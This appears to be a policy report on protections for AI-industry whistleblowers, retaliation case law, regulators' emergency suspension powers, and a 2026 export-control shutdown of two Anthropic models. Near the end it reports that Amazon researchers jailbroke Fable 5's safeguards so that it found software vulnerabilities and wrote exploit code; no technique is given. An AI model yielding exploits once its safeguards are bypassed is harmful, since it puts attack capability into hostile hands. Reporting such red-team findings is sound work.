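A company can write the routing rules before anyone is accused. Reports about a release could go automatically to compliance and to the chair of an independent board committee. If a report names the chair, a second director would receive it in the chair's place. The rules should also exclude everyone who handled the disputed results from receiving the report, so that the evaluator doesn't have to guess who is guilty. An outside firm could apply the rules and record who opens each report, and no executive should be able to change the rules alone. But directors would receive many minor complaints and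 would need their own staff to sort them.

This also fails if the directors are complicit or depend heavily on the chief executive. The evaluator then has to report outside the company, to the Attorney General or the AI Office. She may want to do so even if she trusts one director, because SB 53's list of protected recipients includes "a person with authority over the covered employee" but does not name directors. A court would probably count a director as such a person, since the board is in charge of the company, but she would risk being unprotected.

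### When only a few people knew

Anonymity is not much help if only four people saw the original scores, because the chief executive can work out which of them also had access to the slides. The institute thinks companies will often be able to identify internal reporters, especially if only covered employees can use the channel, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying. The law also doesn't require the Attorney General's channel to be anonymous or confidential. The AI Office promises confidentiality, but if it asks the company for a particular set of scores, the request may reveal who made the report.

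Investigators can make this harder by asking for a wide range of records, such as every dangerous-capability test from the past year. Better still, the board could have someone outside management regularly compare a sample of its papers with the original test logs. That might reveal the altered scores even if the evaluator never reported them. If she did, the investigator could examine them during the next routine check, and the company would have less reason to suspect that anyone had reported them.

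Routine checks take time, need people who can interpret raw results, and won't uncover pressure or threats that left no record. But they can help an innocent executive. If the scores fell because engineers had added safeguards and rerun the tests, the logs should show that before anyone has to make an accusation.

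## What protects people who report, and how well does it work?

American law mostly protects whistleblowers after retaliation has happened. It forbids retaliation, including dismissal, demotion and threats, but enforcing the ban usually requires a legal claim by someone who has already lost their job. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what that person has to prove and whom they told first.

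### Proving retaliation

Suppose the evaluator who saw the altered risk scores reports them, and two months later her company dismisses her for poor performance. Even if the report was the reason, her managers are unlikely to have written that down. Many federal whistleblower statutes and SB 53 address this problem by dividing the burden of proof between employee and employer.

The employee first has to show that she made a report the statute protects, that her employer knew about it, and that it was a "contributing factor" in the employer's later action against her, though not necessarily the main one. Good performance reviews from before the report would help her. If she shows all this, the employer has to show that it would have dismissed her anyway, and could use earlier warnings or records of dismissing other people for the same thing.

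Trevor Murray's case tested this rule under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. He wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS and complained that colleagues were pressing him to skew it. UBS dismissed him in 2012. A jury found in his favour, and he won $903,300 in damages plus about $1.8 million in legal fees and costs, according to the law firm Miller Nash. An appeals court overturned the verdict because the trial judge hadn't told jurors that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent".

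In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that Murray did not have to prove that UBS acted with retaliatory intent (SCOTUSblog, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*). A manager who feels no hostility towards a whistleblower, and dismisses them only to restore calm in the team, can still be retaliating. About a dozen other federal whistleblower statutes use the same standard, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Favor of Whistleblower Plaintiff* (2024), so the ruling may reach well beyond financial fraud.

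In February 2025, 13 years after UBS dismissed Murray, the appeals court threw out his jury verdict and ordered a new trial. According to Employment Law Worldview, the trial judge had told jurors that a report was a contributing factor if it "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. The appeals court decided that this was too loose because a report has to have actually contributed to the decision.

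### Telling the company first can cost protection

Paul Somers reported suspected securities violations to senior managers at Digital Realty, a property company, but not to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The company fired him in 2014. He sued under the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, which offers double back pay, allows at least six years to sue, and lets people go straight to federal court.

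The Supreme Court unanimously held in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation doesn't extend to people who report only within their company, because the law defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC. Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Limits Whistleblower Protections Under Dodd-Frank* notes that they can still use Sarbanes-Oxley if they complain to the Labor Department in time. The deadline is 180 days, and Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't double back pay as Dodd-Frank does.

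The whistleblower protections in Sarbanes-Oxley worked poorly at first. The Labor Department dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company, according to Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010.

Under the *Digital Realty* rule, an employee who tells the board about a problem before telling the SEC has weaker protection than one who tells the SEC right away. This works against directors, who usually want to hear about a problem before a regulator does. Neither statute does much to protect someone who reports a dangerous AI model unless the company has also misled its investors.

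### Who exposes wrongdoing, and what it costs them

The most widely cited evidence comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales. They studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, mostly by tracing who first revealed the facts behind a stockholder lawsuit. Employees accounted for 17% of these exposures, auditors for 10% and the SEC for 7%. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person was fired, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

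The 82% figure is alarming but uncertain. Seventeen per cent of 216 is only 37 cases, and not all of those employees were named. The sample also leaves out people who reported quietly and persuaded their company to fix the problem, because those cases rarely end in a lawsuit. This selection bias probably makes reporting look more dangerous than it usually is. But the sample also misses people whose employers silenced them before anything became public. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the same three economists, estimates that only about a third of frauds come to light. It compares the frauds found at former clients of Arthur Andersen, an auditor that collapsed in 2002, with those found at other companies, because the former clients' new auditors had reason to look especially hard.

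Internal reports are much more common. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), the accounting researchers Stubben and Welch analysed more than a million reports that employees of American public companies had made through NAVEX, a large hotline provider. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. In a summary for managers, the researchers wrote that each standard deviation of extra hotline use was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% less in settlements over three years.

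A busy hotline may therefore be a good sign. But companies whose staff trust the hotline may also be better run in other ways that reduce lawsuits. Stubben and Welch could not assign hotlines at random, and every company in the data had chosen to buy one. A board should probably worry if its hotline is silent, but it can't assume that collecting more reports would by itself prevent lawsuits.

*The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) gives stronger evidence that fear of losing income keeps people quiet. It uses changes in unemployment benefits across American states. When benefits rose, being fired cost employees less, and they made more complaints to the federal workplace safety agency. The benefits were not designed to encourage whistleblowing, which makes it more plausible that they caused the increase in complaints. Unemployment benefits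 would matter little to an AI researcher with millions in unsold shares, but the same logic suggests that an early guarantee of pay and legal costs could matter more than a large award years later.

### Do cash rewards help?

Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has defrauded the US government and keep 15 to 30% of what the government recovers. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where the government is a major customer and such suits are common, compared with 14% in other industries. But healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so this comparison alone can't isolate the effect of rewards.

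*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) has a better test, based on federal appeals court rulings that made these suits easier or harder to win in different regions at different times. After rulings that favoured whistleblowers, people filed more suits, and the government investigated for longer and joined a larger share of them. A larger share also ended in a settlement.

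This is the best available answer to the objection that rewards attract false reports. If the extra suits had mostly been opportunistic, the government would probably have joined a smaller share of them. Settlements are weaker evidence, because a company may pay to end a bad case. Some reports are certainly false or mistaken, since the government joins only about a quarter of these suits overall. At internal hotlines, which generally pay nothing, companies substantiate somewhat more than 40% of reports by NAVEX's count. But an unsubstantiated report isn't necessarily false, and the accused company decides which reports are substantiated.

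Rewards may also deter wrongdoing. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, compared companies that Dodd-Frank newly exposed to reward-seeking whistleblowers with companies that state laws had already exposed. They estimated that Dodd-Frank made accounting fraud 12 to 22% less likely at the newly exposed companies. Nobody can observe undetected fraud directly, so the estimate depends on how well their indirect measures track it.

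Another worry is that people will bypass their employers to collect a reward. The SEC has reported that around three-quarters of the insiders it paid had raised the problem internally first, though this may not hold for everyone who applies, since the figure covers only people whose tips succeeded. Rewards could also tempt someone to wait while the damage and the eventual fine grow, and even a few days could be too long if the tip concerns a dangerous model release.

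Rewards are harder to design for AI safety than for fraud. Fraud usually leaves money to recover and share with the whistleblower, but a warning that prevents a disaster may not. Even if California paid a whistleblower 30% of the maximum $1 million fine under SB 53, the reward would be $300,000, far less than many AI researchers hold in company shares. A fixed payment for a report that an independent panel finds useful would fit better, though nobody seems to have tested one in this industry.

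### Agreements that buy silence

A company can discourage reports without firing anyone. Departing employees often receive severance pay in return for signing a non-disparagement clause, which forbids even criticism that is true and reveals no secrets. Private companies have further leverage because they can cancel shares under some contracts or decide who may take part in a share sale.

OpenAI used this leverage until 2024. In May of that year, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and keep its existence secret, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, stood to lose nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

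Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he hadn't known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back, some with his signature. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms from its exit papers, told former employees it would not enforce them, and let Kokotajlo keep his shares. The threat had worked without OpenAI ever carrying it out, because people who sign and stay silent never learn whether the company would have taken their shares.

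That July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements also discouraged staff from contacting regulators. An SEC rule already forbids companies from impeding reports to the agency. Senator Chuck Grassley then wrote to Altman about the agreements, and in October OpenAI published the first version of its policy on raising concerns. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. It said in July 2024 that it had removed the terms from its standard form and that people who had signed them could still raise safety concerns.

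The worst contract terms disappeared quickly, though more because of public embarrassment than the law. SB 53 now stops large developers from using contracts to block protected reports, but it doesn't stop them from buying silence about everything else. Without a lawyer, former employees may struggle to tell which reports are protected.

### A federal law for AI insiders

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Unlike SB 53, the bill has no threshold of 50 casualties.

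The bill would protect reports to regulators, the Attorney General, members of Congress, and people inside the company with authority to investigate, so the *Digital Realty* gap would not affect internal reporters. The contributing-factor test would apply, and a successful claimant would get reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The normal deadline for a claim would be six years, and employers could not force the dispute into private arbitration.

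Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill, want several changes. Two of their points matter especially here:

- The words about failing to respond appropriately may require a whistleblower to prove both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly. A company could point to almost any response, however superficial, as a defence.
- The bill doesn't clearly cover people who work for an outside evaluator. If the evaluator in the example worked for such a firm, she could be unprotected against the AI company whose tests she reported.

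They also note that the bill doesn't explicitly protect unvested shares or visa status. For many AI researchers, losing either would hurt more than losing salary. The bill would stop a company from enforcing a secrecy agreement against someone who had made a protected report, but it wouldn't forbid the company from presenting employees with a frightening agreement, as OpenAI did with its exit papers.

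In June 2026 the bill was still in a Senate committee, where only one of the 23 members had co-sponsored it, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill in July because of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower section. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

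### AI cases so far

Most of the public disputes depend on whether the company's stated reason was the real one, which the burden-shifting test is meant to determine.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, sent the board a memo about weak security after a serious incident. "I got an official HR warning for sharing the memo with the board," he said, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak and has said his security concerns were not the cause. Whatever the reason for the dismissal, the warning is hard to defend if his account is right, because a board can't oversee a company whose staff need management's permission to contact it.

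In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost no one can prove her firing was retaliation. Outsiders would find it equally hard to rule out the company's account, because the evidence about her conduct is also private.

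Devin Kim joined Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2024 and soon moved into a leadership position. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) describes the lawsuit he filed in California in June 2026. Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that his own supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, resisted it. He alleges that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. If that is true, a manager used dismissal to stop information from reaching the people above him.

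SB 53's protections took effect in January 2026, too late to cover Kim. That may be why he argues in his complaint that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would break existing laws. He seeks damages from xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, for retaliation and wrongful discharge. This is only his side of the case, and neither company had commented when he filed the complaint.

### When reporting means sharing secrets

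The dispute over OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 is partly about what a company may keep secret. Chan reports that the researchers said in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, and that the company's statements about the firings had made colleagues afraid to speak. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Such information could help an attacker, even if the person receiving it has good intentions.

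Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told followers that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private outside groups, and that there probably shouldn't be one. He withheld judgment on whether OpenAI had been right to fire the three employees. His general point is persuasive, because regulators are legally required to protect what they receive, whereas almost anyone can found a safety organisation, and a company cannot recover a secret once it has spread.

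The objection is much weaker against reports to government or to a company's own directors. Since 2016, federal law has given people immunity for confidentially disclosing a trade secret to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't clearly cover dangers that aren't illegal, which is a good reason to include them in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. No one seems to have good data on how often whistleblowers' reports leak valuable technology, so claims about the size of this risk rest mostly on anecdotes.

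OpenAI had also invited METR to investigate, and Korbak was the company's technical contact, so whether he broke a rule depends on what OpenAI had authorised him to share. An independent director could compare his messages with the terms of METR's access, and check whether OpenAI had fired other people for similar breaches, without publishing anything sensitive.

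## When may a regulator act first and hold the hearing afterwards?

A whistleblower's warning does little good if the regulator must complete a full hearing before stopping anything. American regulators in several industries can issue emergency orders, which take effect immediately and leave the hearing until later. The Constitution limits this power because it forbids governments to take a person's liberty or property without due process of law, and property can include a licence or a job. These limits apply to regulators but not to private boards. An agency must normally hold a hearing before its final order takes effect, as Justia's *Procedural Due Process* explains, and courts have been defining the exceptions for more than a century.

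### Forty-seven barrels of poultry

In October 1906 Chicago's health inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a cold-storage company, saying the meat had gone bad and they would destroy it. The company replied that the poultry was sound and would keep for another three months, leaving plenty of time for a hearing. When it refused to hand over the barrels, the inspectors stopped its entire business, which was storing about $2 million worth of goods.

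In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908), all but one of the U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that the city could destroy unfit food without holding a hearing first. Waiting for a hearing would have meant guarding the barrels of poultry, which might still have reached customers. The owner could sue afterwards, and the officials would then have to prove to a jury that the food was unfit, because their earlier finding would not bind the owner.

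The company's lawyers objected that the city would destroy the evidence by destroying the poultry. The Court never really answered this objection, but it did say that closing the whole warehouse seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible".

### The three factors

The modern test comes from a dispute about disability benefits. In 1972 officials decided that a man named Eldridge was no longer disabled and stopped his payments. They had sent him a questionnaire, consulted his doctor and a psychiatrist, given him their reasons and let him respond in writing. But he could not have a full hearing until after the payments stopped. Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, wrote for the Supreme Court that this was enough. He told courts to weigh three factors:

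- the private interest that the government's action affects;
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much extra safeguards would probably reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Eldridge's interest was serious, since a final decision could take more than a year. But he would get full back pay if he won, and disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need. The risk of error was fairly low because the decision rested mostly on doctors' written reports. Powell contrasted this with welfare cases, which often depend on whether a witness is telling the truth. By the same reasoning, a regulator can often judge a product from test records, but if it accuses an executive of lying, it usually needs to hear the executive's answer in person.

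### The banker and the horse trainer

In December 1986 a federal grand jury indicted Mallen, the president of a bank in Kanawha, Iowa, for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the bank's regulator. The next month the FDIC suspended him without a hearing. The law entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of asking for one, and a decision within 60 days of the hearing. The FDIC scheduled his hearing for 19 days after his request, but he sued before then. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the procedure in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988).

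Nine years earlier, the U.S. Supreme Court had sided with John Barchi, a suspended horse trainer, in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979). A horse he trained had finished second in a harness race in New York and then tested positive for a drug. Two lie-detector tests supported Barchi's claim that he had known nothing about it. The state suspended his licence for 15 days.

The Court accepted that New York could suspend Barchi, the trainer, before holding a hearing. At that stage, the state could rely on a testing official's word without cross-examination, and on its rules presuming that he had at least been negligent. But New York law set no date for the hearing and gave officials up to 30 days after it to decide. Barchi could easily have served his whole suspension before the state had to prove anything, and the Court held that this violated due process.

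A hearing could still help Mallen because his suspension would last until the criminal case ended or the FDIC lifted it. If he won after 90 days, he could return to work, whereas Barchi's 15-day suspension would already have ended by then. How long a regulator can wait to hold a hearing depends on how soon the harm becomes irreversible, so no single number of days is safe for every kind of order.

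The Court also relied on the grand jury's independent finding of probable cause to think that Mallen had committed a crime, which it described as perhaps the most significant point. This finding was especially important because the FDIC was the alleged victim of his lies and might have been too quick to believe he was guilty. The Court added that the indictment had already damaged his reputation, so the suspension was unlikely to make it much worse. A regulator that suspends an executive based only on its own suspicions can't rely on either argument.

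An accusation can be wrong even when it comes from an independent source. In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), a state university suspended one of its police officers without pay after his arrest on drug charges, which prosecutors dropped within a week. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the university did not owe him a hearing before suspending him, but sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the university had heard him soon enough afterwards.

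### Banks

In 1966 Congress gave regulators the power to suspend indicted bank officers but did not provide for a hearing, either before or after the suspension. A court ruled in 1976 that officers must get a prompt hearing afterwards, and Congress added the deadlines that later applied to Mallen.

Regulators can also suspend an officer who has not been charged with a crime. Under the banking statute, published by the Federal Reserve, they must first serve a notice that they intend to remove the officer and set out the facts. The grounds for removal are demanding, and include misconduct that harmed the bank or enriched the officer, combined with dishonesty or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. The regulator can then suspend the officer if this is necessary to protect the bank or its depositors. The officer has ten days to ask a federal court for a stay.

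A suspended officer may not vote for a bank's directors. So a controlling stockholder under suspension couldn't vote to replace the board, as CBS's special committee feared Shari Redstone would. If suspensions leave the board of a national bank without a quorum, the remaining directors take over the board's powers. If none remain, the regulator appoints temporary directors. OpenAI's directors had no comparable help keeping the company running after they dismissed Altman.

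If a practice is likely to make a bank insolvent or harm its depositors before a hearing is over, the regulator can issue a temporary order to stop it. The order can also limit what a particular officer does without removing that person from the job. If a bank's records are so incomplete or inaccurate that the regulator can't determine its condition, the regulator can order it to stop whatever caused the problem or to correct the records. This power is useful against an executive who controls the information, because the regulator can act without first determining the bank's condition.

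### Aircraft and reactors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend or revoke the certificates of pilots, aircraft and manufacturers. The U.S. Code normally requires it to explain its reasons and hear the holder first, and an appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, puts the order on hold. In an emergency, the order takes effect immediately. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the NTSB to review whether the emergency is real, and the NTSB must answer within five days. It has 60 days to decide the whole appeal. The FAA can also ground a whole fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

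Congress added the five-day review in 2000. AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”* reports that supporters, including pilots' unions and airline groups, said certificate holders had no due process at all. The title refers to Bob Hoover, a well-known air-show pilot whom the FAA grounded in the early 1990s over doubts about his mental fitness. He did not get his American medical certificate back until 1995. A judge from outside the FAA conducts the review quickly, but on paper and without a hearing, under a rule reproduced by CustomsMobile. The review is therefore better suited to catching an exaggerated emergency than a false accusation.

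The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can make an order effective immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if a violation was wilful. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2.202 Orders*, anyone who challenges the immediate effect must first present evidence that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The NRC's staff must then show "adequate evidence", a standard close to the probable cause that police need for an arrest. The presiding officer can't pause the order while considering the challenge, and a ruling against the staff has no effect until the commissioners act on it.

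The case of Joseph Shea, a vice president at the Tennessee Valley Authority, tested this standard. Shea had dismissed a manager at the Authority, which operates nuclear plants, after she complained about retaliation by her own boss. In August 2020 the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) banned him from nuclear work for five years, effective immediately. In *In the Matter of Joseph Shea* (2020), a three-judge panel within the NRC ruled that the ban should not have taken immediate effect. To act against Shea personally, the staff needed evidence that he knew he was doing something wrong, and they admitted they had no direct evidence. The Authority's internal review board had told him that he could dismiss the manager, Beth Wetzel, on other grounds.

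The ruling came 71 days after the order. It did not settle whether the ban was justified, or whether Shea's employer had broken the rule against retaliation, which doesn't require proof of intent. The standard was low, but the staff could not meet it when they had to show what an executive had been thinking.

### Shares, and a British comparison

The SEC can suspend trading in a security for up to ten business days, without accusing anyone, if it believes the public interest and the protection of investors require it. In the 1970s it suspended trading in Canadian Javelin's shares for more than a year by issuing one ten-day order after another. The Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) that the SEC could not keep renewing a suspension based on the same circumstances.

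In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can restrict a firm's business immediately if it reasonably considers this necessary. The firm can then put its case to the FCA and has 28 days to refer the matter to an independent tribunal. The tribunal can suspend the restriction while it considers the case, but only if this would not endanger the people the restriction protects. In late 2021 the FCA moved most of these decisions from a committee largely separate from its management to senior staff, which made the process faster but less independent.

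The FCA can also restrict a type of product for up to 12 months without the usual public consultation. It did this in January 2020 to stop firms from mass-marketing speculative mini-bonds, a risky kind of corporate debt, to ordinary investors. It consulted during the year and then made the ban permanent.

The table compares the main powers. The FCA row covers restrictions on individual firms.

| Power | Target | Trigger | Who decides | Initial standard | Duration | Time to a hearing | Outside review |
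|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank: temporary order | Activity or a person's conduct | Likely insolvency or harm to depositors | Bank regulator | Regulator's own finding | Until the case ends | 30–60 days after notice | District court, within 10 days |
| Bank: suspension before removal | Person | Needed to protect the bank or depositors | Bank regulator | Regulator's own finding | Until the case ends | 30–60 days after notice | District court, within 10 days |
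| Bank: suspension after a charge | Person | Possible threat to depositors or public confidence | Bank regulator | Formal criminal charge | Until the charge is resolved or the regulator lifts it | 30 days after request, then 60 to decide | No special appeal route |
| Aviation: emergency order | Person, product or company | Safety requires immediate effect | FAA | FAA's own finding | Until the appeal ends | Paper review in 5 days; final decision in 60 | NTSB, then appeals court |
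| Nuclear: immediate order | Person or activity | Public safety or interest, or a wilful violation | NRC | Adequate evidence | Until further order | "Expeditiously", with no fixed date | Appeals court, after the agency's final decision |
| SEC: trading suspension | Product | Public interest and investor protection | SEC | SEC's opinion | 10 business days | None guaranteed; can petition the SEC | Appeals court |
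| FCA: immediate restriction | Company's activity | Risk to consumers, or failure to meet licence conditions | FCA | Reasonable belief that it is necessary | Until lifted or expired | Firm responds within a period the FCA sets | Tribunal, within 28 days |

The aviation system has the strongest early check because a separate agency must respond within days. Bank officers can go straight to a judge, but the statute sets no deadline for a ruling. The SEC has the most freedom to act at the start, but it has the least time.

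### How often regulators use these powers

Reliable figures on how often emergency orders fail are scarce, and even simple counts can mislead. In May 2012 the SEC suspended trading in 379 companies in one day, but they were dormant shells that fraudsters might have used, and few had anyone likely to object. For most other powers, the evidence consists of individual cases such as Shea's. In 1985, for example, a court put an FDIC suspension on hold and sent it back to the agency, according to law.co.

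A low reversal rate would not prove that the orders were sound, because some people can't afford to challenge them and others settle so that they can return to work. A ten-day trading suspension will usually expire before an appeals court can rule on it. In *Sloan*, the Supreme Court heard the case after the suspensions had ended, partly because such orders would otherwise escape review.

### When a temporary order does permanent harm

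The main objection to these powers is that a temporary order can have permanent effects. After a trading suspension ends, brokers must review up-to-date information about the company before they can resume quoting prices for a share that trades outside the main exchanges, and some may decide not to bother. A suspended executive may find that customers have left and a successor has settled in. Four justices, concurring in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Barry v. Barchi*, wrote that a full hearing must come while serious and potentially irreparable harm can still be avoided, either before the suspension or immediately after it. One of them, John Paul Stevens, later wrote the *Mallen* opinion that allowed 90 days.

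Acting first can also harm innocent outsiders. In June 2020 the FCA froze the British arm of Wirecard, a payments company, after its German parent collapsed in an accounting scandal. Customers of several payment apps that relied on the British arm lost access to their money for days before the FCA lifted the main restrictions.

But waiting can also do permanent harm, so the case for acting first is strongest when delay could kill people and a mistaken order would cost only money that someone can repay. It is weaker when the order would end a career and the danger is vague or distant.

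An expiry date is the simplest safeguard, because the regulator has to justify any further delay. Rail regulation lacks this protection, since the U.S. Code's *Emergency authority* lets the Transportation Secretary keep an emergency order in force for as long as the emergency exists. But a short deadline may force a regulator either to lift an order before it understands the danger or to rush out a poor decision. *Mallen* recognised that a suspended officer also has an interest in a careful decision.

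Requiring fresh findings for each renewal, as in *Sloan*, stops a regulator from extending a ten-day order to a year. But it could also reward a company that withholds evidence until the order expires. A rule modelled on the banking rule for inadequate records could address this. If a company doesn't hand over test results that the regulator needs, the regulator could treat the refusal as grounds for renewal, perhaps with a limit on the number of such renewals.

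A narrow order does less damage if it is mistaken. Chicago could have taken 47 barrels and left the rest of the warehouse running. A bank regulator can bar an officer from approving loans without suspending that person from all duties. But narrow orders are easier to evade, especially if the people carrying them out still report to the restricted executive.

Compensation is the weakest of these safeguards today, even though the 1908 decision depended on it. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Gaubert* (1991) that a savings bank's former chairman could not sue the government over regulators' supervision of the bank, because their decisions involved policy judgment. The FCA is also immune from most claims for damages unless it acted in bad faith or violated human rights. Without this protection, a regulator might be too afraid of lawsuits to act, particularly when an order could cause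 losses larger than the regulator's whole budget, as halting a leading AI model might. An industry-funded scheme with capped payments could cover part of the loss from a mistaken order, though a small company might still fail before the money arrived.

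## What emergency powers do governments have over AI models?

The US government has emergency powers over banks and aircraft, but no statute for halting a dangerous AI model in an emergency. When it wanted to stop two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used export law, and they went offline worldwide for almost three weeks. The main proposals since then differ over who should be able to order a halt, what evidence they should need, and how soon an independent reviewer should check the order. The European Union already has a power written for AI models, but it is designed for slower decisions.

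### How a jailbreak became a worldwide shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations that would use it for defence. It released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block dangerous requests.

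Within days, researchers at Amazon found a "jailbreak", a way around those safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

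Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model.

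American users lost access too, although the letter did not mention them. Under the "deemed export" rule, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. The ban therefore covered foreign residents and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

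When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick to say that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

### The legal grounds

Commerce often tells companies by private letter that they need a licence for a particular sale, such as chip-making equipment to a Chinese buyer. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two grounds in Commerce's letter to Anthropic. One was a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule for items that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might obtain.

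Neither ground fits easily. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and it had said in three published opinions that remote access to software was not an export. It had also never used these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

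### Who raised the alarm, and with what interests

Amazon's warning is more believable because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose money if the government shut down Anthropic's best product. But Amazon also builds its own AI models and runs cloud services that hackers might attack with Fable 5. Jassy told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him, though the government acted only against Anthropic.

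The other companies that called are harder to assess, because Axios did not name them. If any were Anthropic's competitors, they had an obvious conflict of interest. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests, which should have made it less dependent on these callers, but it has not published the tests.

The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused earlier in 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or to control autonomous weapons. The administration responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk", a designation no American company had received before, and Anthropic challenged this in court. On the night of the shutdown, Albergotti (2026) asked in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* whether the directive was political retribution.

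### The government's case

Anthropic had said in April that an earlier version of Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly. Fable 5 relied on safeguards to keep similar abilities from the public, and a major technology company had now reported a way around them. Officials who took Anthropic's warnings seriously had good reason to worry.

Officials also had reasons to doubt Anthropic's judgment. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Even so, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and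 Nolan cite.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access, and accused the company of a "lack of seriousness". An administration official said that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos, which would explain why the order affected only Anthropic.

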